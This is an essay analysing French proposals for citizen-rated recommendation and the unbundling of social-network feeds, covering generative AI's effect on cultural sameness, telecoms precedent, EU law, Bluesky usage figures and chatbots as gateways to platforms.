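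The researchers' method raises a larger difficulty for Alombert. They used software to classify the posts, so they did not need thousands of volunteers. This gets around the shortage of raters but gives up what she values most, because citizens no longer do the judging and whoever writes the classifier's instructions becomes the editor. The most practical compromise seems to be a mixed system, where people judge a sample and software extends their judgements to the rest. It would need regular checks that the software still agrees with the people.

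### Generative AI, originality and sameness

In the 2024 note, Alombert argues that generative AI makes the problem more urgent. It can produce false stories in bulk and supply the fake accounts that promote them. Such accounts could also submit ratings, which threatens her remedy.

Alombert also argues, more ambitiously, that because language models calculate probable continuations of a text, they cannot produce anything improbable, original or singular. As their output fills the web, later models will train on it, and she expects this "squared" probability to make content more and more alike.

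The claim about what models can do is wrong. A model assigns probabilities to many possible next words, and the software usually samples from them instead of always taking the most likely one. Even a series of fairly likely words soon produces text nobody has written before. Developers also train models by rewarding correct answers, which can strengthen approaches that were rare in the original data.

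Alombert partly concedes the point. She recalls the surprising moves that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, used to beat the world's best players, and she accepts that generated content can feed human creativity. Since 2024, AI has also found proofs that mathematicians had long sought without success. These are original by any ordinary standard, so AlphaGo can no longer be dismissed as a special case because Go is a board game with fixed rules. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples (cases that disprove a conjecture) made up only a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

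Whether AI makes culture more uniform is a separate question, because a tool capable of originality can still give millions of people much the same answer. The evidence supports Alombert better on this point. In 2025 Liwei Jiang and colleagues put open-ended questions to more than 70 language models and found that different models often gave very similar answers. The same year, Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues found that AI writing suggestions led Indian participants to write in a more Western style.

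Tuning on human feedback, more than prediction itself, may be what makes writing more alike. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He asked people to write essays with one of two older language models or with none. Essays became more alike when people used the model tuned on human feedback, but not when they used the one trained only to predict text. If this holds for newer models, developers could reduce the sameness by changing how they tune them.

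Contributive recommendation would not necessarily correct it. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, some writers received story ideas from an AI model. Readers judged their stories more creative and better written than those of unaided writers, but the stories resembled each other more. People rating such stories one at a time would therefore rank the more uniform ones higher. To get variety, a group would have to ask its raters about it or build it into the ranking. Tournesol's ten criteria do not include originality.

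## Obliging platforms to admit outside recommendation services

However carefully a group of jazz musicians ranks videos, few listeners will see the ranking unless YouTube displays it. Tournesol works around this with a browser extension. Toledano, Alombert and Cattan wanted a more solid solution, and their February 2024 paper sets out how public authorities could make large networks admit outside recommendation services.

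### A network as a bundle of services

Toledano and colleagues argue that a social network is a bundle of functions, including recommendation, moderation, search and the format of posts, each of which could be a separate market. At present the owner has a monopoly on all of them within its network. Their example is X, whose transparency reports showed fewer than 100 people moderating French-language content. If outside firms could offer moderation on X, even a small firm might compete with a team of that size, and it could spread its costs by serving several networks. X would still have to deal with illegal posts that people report to it. The outside firms would compete on other moderation, such as filtering insults according to how many a user is willing to read.

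The council was interested in this before Alombert joined, and in 2020 it published *Concurrence et régulation des plateformes*, a case study on connecting social networks. Toledano and Cattan had both worked at Arcep, the French telecoms regulator, and much of the paper applies telecoms thinking to social media.

The paper makes opening the networks depend on an economic study. Toledano and colleagues want a "trusted platform", perhaps run with a research institute such as Inria, to measure how much value press articles and other content bring to AI companies and social networks. During the study, publishers would suspend their refusals to let AI companies use their work, so that researchers could observe real conditions. Toledano and colleagues argue that without such figures, nobody can say when a network should open or on what terms. Alombert is more impatient in her own March note, where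 she writes that only one legal step remains and that unbundling would be easy to put into effect. The joint paper is more realistic about the difficulty, but its condition could delay opening for years, especially since the platforms hold most of the data.

### Five ways to open a network

The paper lists five means, roughly in order of how far they reach into the platform.

| Means | What the user gains | What the platform must open | What blocks it |
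|---|---|---|---|
| More choice within the platform | Several feeds and finer moderation settings | Nothing to outsiders | The company designs every option |
| Browser plug-ins | Other recommendations, shown over the normal page | Nothing, but it must tolerate the plug-in | Terms of service, and the use of phone apps instead of browsers |
| Middleware | An outside service that filters or re-ranks posts | Its posts, and a way to receive the new order | Platforms have no general duty to provide either |
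| Third-party apps | A different application for the same network | A public programming interface (API), through which other software can read and write posts | High prices or closure |
| Unbundling | A choice of provider for each function | The resources each provider needs, on regulated terms | It needs a law, a price and a regulator |

More choice within the platform is the easiest change to obtain. In December 2025 Instagram began letting some users see and edit the topics its software predicts will interest them. This is useful, but Instagram still decides how to rank posts on those topics.

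Plug-ins don't need the company's cooperation, but the company can still retaliate against their developers. In 2021 Facebook banned the British developer Louis Barclay for life over a plug-in that let people empty their feeds by unfollowing everyone. Third-party apps depend even more on the company. Twitter shut out the main ones in January 2023. A few months later, the developer of Apollo, a popular app for reading Reddit, closed it after calculating that Reddit's new prices would cost him about 20 million dollars a year.

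Unbundling differs from the other four in both reach and kind. It is a legal right of access that would stop a platform from cutting off software such as middleware and apps.

### The telecoms precedent

France Télécom once owned nearly all the copper lines between French homes and telephone exchanges, and no rival could afford to lay a second line to every house. From 2001, an EU regulation required the company to let competitors put their own equipment in its exchanges and rent the lines at controlled prices. The French called this *dégroupage*, or unbundling. Alombert recalls that unbundling took a fight with France Télécom, and she expects another with the social networks.

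The comparison holds in two respects. A newcomer cannot reproduce everyone's contacts on Instagram, just as it could not duplicate the copper network. Meta would also keep Instagram and its own feed, as France Télécom kept its lines and its own internet service.

The comparison with opening copper lines to competing internet providers fails mainly over money and other people's data. A regulator could estimate the cost of a line from the cable, ducts and repairs, but a place in someone's feed has no such cost, and its value comes largely from the advertising around it. Competing internet providers also had paying customers from the start, while a recommendation service run by a group of jazz musicians may never have any. A household could change internet provider without affecting its neighbours' lines, but a feed consists of posts by other people, who may not want another company to process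 their posts.

Software also changes constantly, so disputes over access would keep arising. In an interview with Forestier for the *Revue politique et parlementaire*, Cattan imagined a network citing security to refuse an extension that protects children. Someone impartial would have to decide quickly whether the security concern was genuine. In telecoms, Arcep settles such disputes in under four months. It had 170 staff for French telecoms alone, while the Commission had a little over a hundred to supervise digital companies across Europe. Cattan therefore wanted European rules that national regulators would help enforce.

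### Choosing who selects the posts

Alombert takes much of her version of the proposal from Maria Luisa Stasi, a competition lawyer at the free-expression organisation Article 19. Stasi explains it in *Social media*, an interview by the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique. When people open an Instagram account, Instagram would ask them who should select the posts they see. They could pick Instagram or another provider, and change later. Stasi wants Instagram's own selection to apply only if people actively choose it. She also stresses that this would separate functions without breaking up the company, which makes it easier to defend as proportionate.

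Social networks say they are not publishers, and the law generally treats them as hosts of other people's content. Alombert also argues that they should therefore not be able to impose an editorial line through their algorithms. Users who like TikTok's selection could keep it, but they should have an alternative. She thinks companies might benefit too, because they would have less responsibility and could concentrate on keeping content legal.

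This argument is strong as a point about fairness. In American courts the large platforms have defended their ranking as editorial expression, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court largely accepted that view of their main feeds. They can hardly claim a publisher's freedom while relying on a host's protection from liability. The argument is weaker under European law, because a host may rank posts without becoming a publisher. France's Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE) recommended making the platforms publishers instead. That would make them answerable for what they show, but it would also give them a reason to delete anything risky, and users would still have only one feed.

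Alombert's suggestion that platforms could shed responsibility also leaves open who would answer for harmful recommendations. The DSA imposes its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a small company selecting TikTok videos for teenagers would escape them.

### Costs, privacy and imitation

Toledano and colleagues mention three ways to support an outside service: more advertising, volunteers or an extra charge. More advertising would bring back the problem Alombert wants to solve. Volunteers are scarce, as Tournesol shows, and a charge would favour people with money. In her note, Alombert accepts that platforms may deserve compensation in some cases, and wants prices that small providers can afford.

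Suppose an outside feed reduced the time people spent on Facebook by a fifth, and revenue fell in proportion. At the 2018 figure of 2.92 dollars a month per European user, Facebook would lose about 58 cents per user each month, or 7 million dollars a year for a million users. A large newspaper group might pay that much in compensation, but a citizens' association could not. Revenue per user has risen since 2018, which would increase the amount, but the experiments with re-ranked feeds suggest that time spent would fall by much less than a fifth. Requiring full compensation would exclude the groups Alombert has in mind, so the state would have to subsidise them or platforms would have to bear part of the loss.

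The Cambridge Analytica scandal, which Alombert's note cites against the platforms, also illustrates the privacy risk of opening them to outsiders. A political consultancy obtained the data of 87 million Facebook users through an outside quiz app, which used an interface that Facebook had opened to developers. Most of the people affected had never used the app. Stasi accepts that unbundling would spread data among more companies and asks for safeguards. One possible safeguard is for the platform to run the outside service's ranking software on its own computers, so that the data never leave. This would require trusting the platform to run the software faithfully.

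Newcomers might also copy engagement ranking, since it is profitable. Alombert and Stasi reply that regulators could support services run in the public interest and penalise business models that exploit users. But regulators who could penalise newcomers could also penalise TikTok, and unbundling would then matter less. I think the better reply is that people would be better off with ten competing feeds, even if eight were bad, than with one bad feed.

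### What Bluesky and Mastodon show

Bluesky, a network that began as a project inside Twitter, already lets anyone build a feed that recommends posts. The builder's software sends Bluesky a list of posts in a chosen order, and Bluesky fetches and displays them. Mastodon is more decentralized, with thousands of connected servers under different owners and more than twenty outside apps that can display its posts. Outside recommendation is therefore technically possible, though it is easier on these networks than it would be on Facebook because most of their posts are public.

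They are much less encouraging about demand. Slashdot's *Bluesky's Active User Base Shrinks 52% Over 18 Months* cites estimates by the data firm Similarweb, first reported by TechCrunch, that Bluesky's mobile app averaged 22.1 million monthly users in the last quarter of 2024, after many people left X, but only 10.7 million in the second quarter of 2026. In July 2026 it had about 3 million daily users, a quarter fewer than a year before. Daring Fireball's *Bluesky’s Active User Base Is Shrinking, and Remains Tiny Compared to Threads* (2026) rightly warns against trusting such outside estimates too far, though a fall of this size is unlikely to be an error. Mastodon is smaller still, with about 2.5 million monthly users at its peak in late 2022 and fewer than a million by 2025.

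These figures do not show that people dislike choosing their feeds. Bluesky still lacked private accounts, drafts and longer videos when *Bluesky teases 2026 roadmap* appeared, and its head of product admitted that the "basics need to be solid". People also leave a network when their friends do. But being able to choose their feeds has not been enough to keep them, and Bluesky planned to improve Discover, the feed it runs for its users.

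Cattan nevertheless moved towards networks of this kind. In April 2025, his *D’autres réseaux sociaux sont possibles* (Cattan, 2025) called for open protocols, shared technical rules that let separate networks exchange posts as email providers exchange messages. He still wanted telecoms-style access rules, but he thought most elected politicians in Europe were completely opposed to taking control of the platforms. The usage figures support access rules instead, because if people stay on the big networks, they need to be able to choose a recommendation service there.

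### What European law requires so far

Apart from its rule on feeds without profiling, the DSA obliges platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations. The Commission can also press the largest platforms to change their recommendation systems when those systems create serious risks to society. None of this obliges a platform to admit an outside provider.

Users have had trouble keeping even a feed without profiling. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court found that Facebook and Instagram kept returning users to the profiled feed after they had chosen one without profiling, and ordered Meta to respect their choice in the Netherlands.

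The Digital Markets Act (DMA), which deals with market power, requires the largest messaging services, but not social networks, to connect with rivals that ask. The first connections suggest that this can be slow. WhatsApp's duty began in March 2024, but Meta only announced links with two little-known apps, BirdyChat and Haiket, in November 2025.

Stasi thinks the Commission could impose unbundling under Article 6(12), which requires fair conditions of access for businesses that use large social networks. The article does not mention recommendation, though. A platform would argue that it protects only businesses already using the network, such as advertisers and publishers, so an explicit obligation would be far safer.

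### The consultation's answer and what followed

President Macron opened the États généraux de l'information in October 2023. After 174 hearings and a citizens' assembly, its steering committee published its conclusions, *Protéger et développer le droit à l'information*, on 12 September 2024. Proposal 11 calls for a "pluralism of algorithms", in which users could choose who provides their recommendations and moderation. The committee compares this with a 1947 French law that guaranteed every newspaper a place in the kiosks.

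The proposal clearly draws on the February paper. Like the paper, it describes platforms as sums of separate functions and uses Bluesky, Tournesol and Mastodon as examples, and it presents the means in much the same order. One working group, chaired by the former Arcep head Sébastien Soriano, quotes a line from the paper.

Under the committee's timetable, France would first ask the Commission to accept configurable feeds as a remedy under the DSA and to stop terms of service from obstructing plug-ins. It would then seek compulsory open interfaces in the DMA review due in May 2026, and possibly full unbundling later. The committee rejected publisher status for platforms, which it thought would raise "probably inextricable" problems.

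Macron had dissolved the National Assembly in June 2024, and the Forum on Information and Democracy's *Etats Généraux de l’Information* (2024) noted that the changed political situation made the consultation's effects uncertain. France can do little alone in any case. In November 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a member state may not impose general rules of this kind on online companies based in another member state, and most large platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland.

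By December 2026 neither France nor the EU had made unbundling compulsory, and the DMA's duty to connect with rivals still covered only messaging. The EU came closest with its July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, which advise platforms to give more weight to what children say they want to see than to what holds their attention. This resembles Alombert's idea of ranking, but the platform still does the ranking. In France, age limits have received far more political attention than unbundling.

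### Chatbots as the way in

Toledano and colleagues ended by forecasting that people might soon reach social networks through a chatbot, which would filter posts, summarise discussions and gather conversations from several networks in one place. They saw early signs in the Rabbit R1, a pocket device meant to operate apps for its user, and in the search service Perplexity, which could answer questions using only YouTube or only Reddit as a source. They feared that each network would become accessible only through its owner's chatbot, and they wanted any chatbot to be able to connect to any network.

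The Rabbit R1 failed within weeks of its release in 2024. The broader forecast has come partly true, since chatbots answer questions using Reddit posts, but people still open Instagram or TikTok to browse. The fear of closure has proved more accurate. Meta has built its own assistant into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and X merged in March 2025 with xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. Reddit sells Google and OpenAI access to its posts, and has sued Anthropic and Perplexity for taking them without permission. In December 2025 the Commission opened an investigation into Meta's decision to bar rival AI assistants from WhatsApp.

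AI agents that operate a web browser may offer another route. An agent could read someone's feed, discard most of it and present the rest in a better order, without any special interface. It would be a far more capable version of the browser plug-in and would face the same legal threat. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 to stop its agent from shopping in customers' accounts, even though the customers had asked it to.
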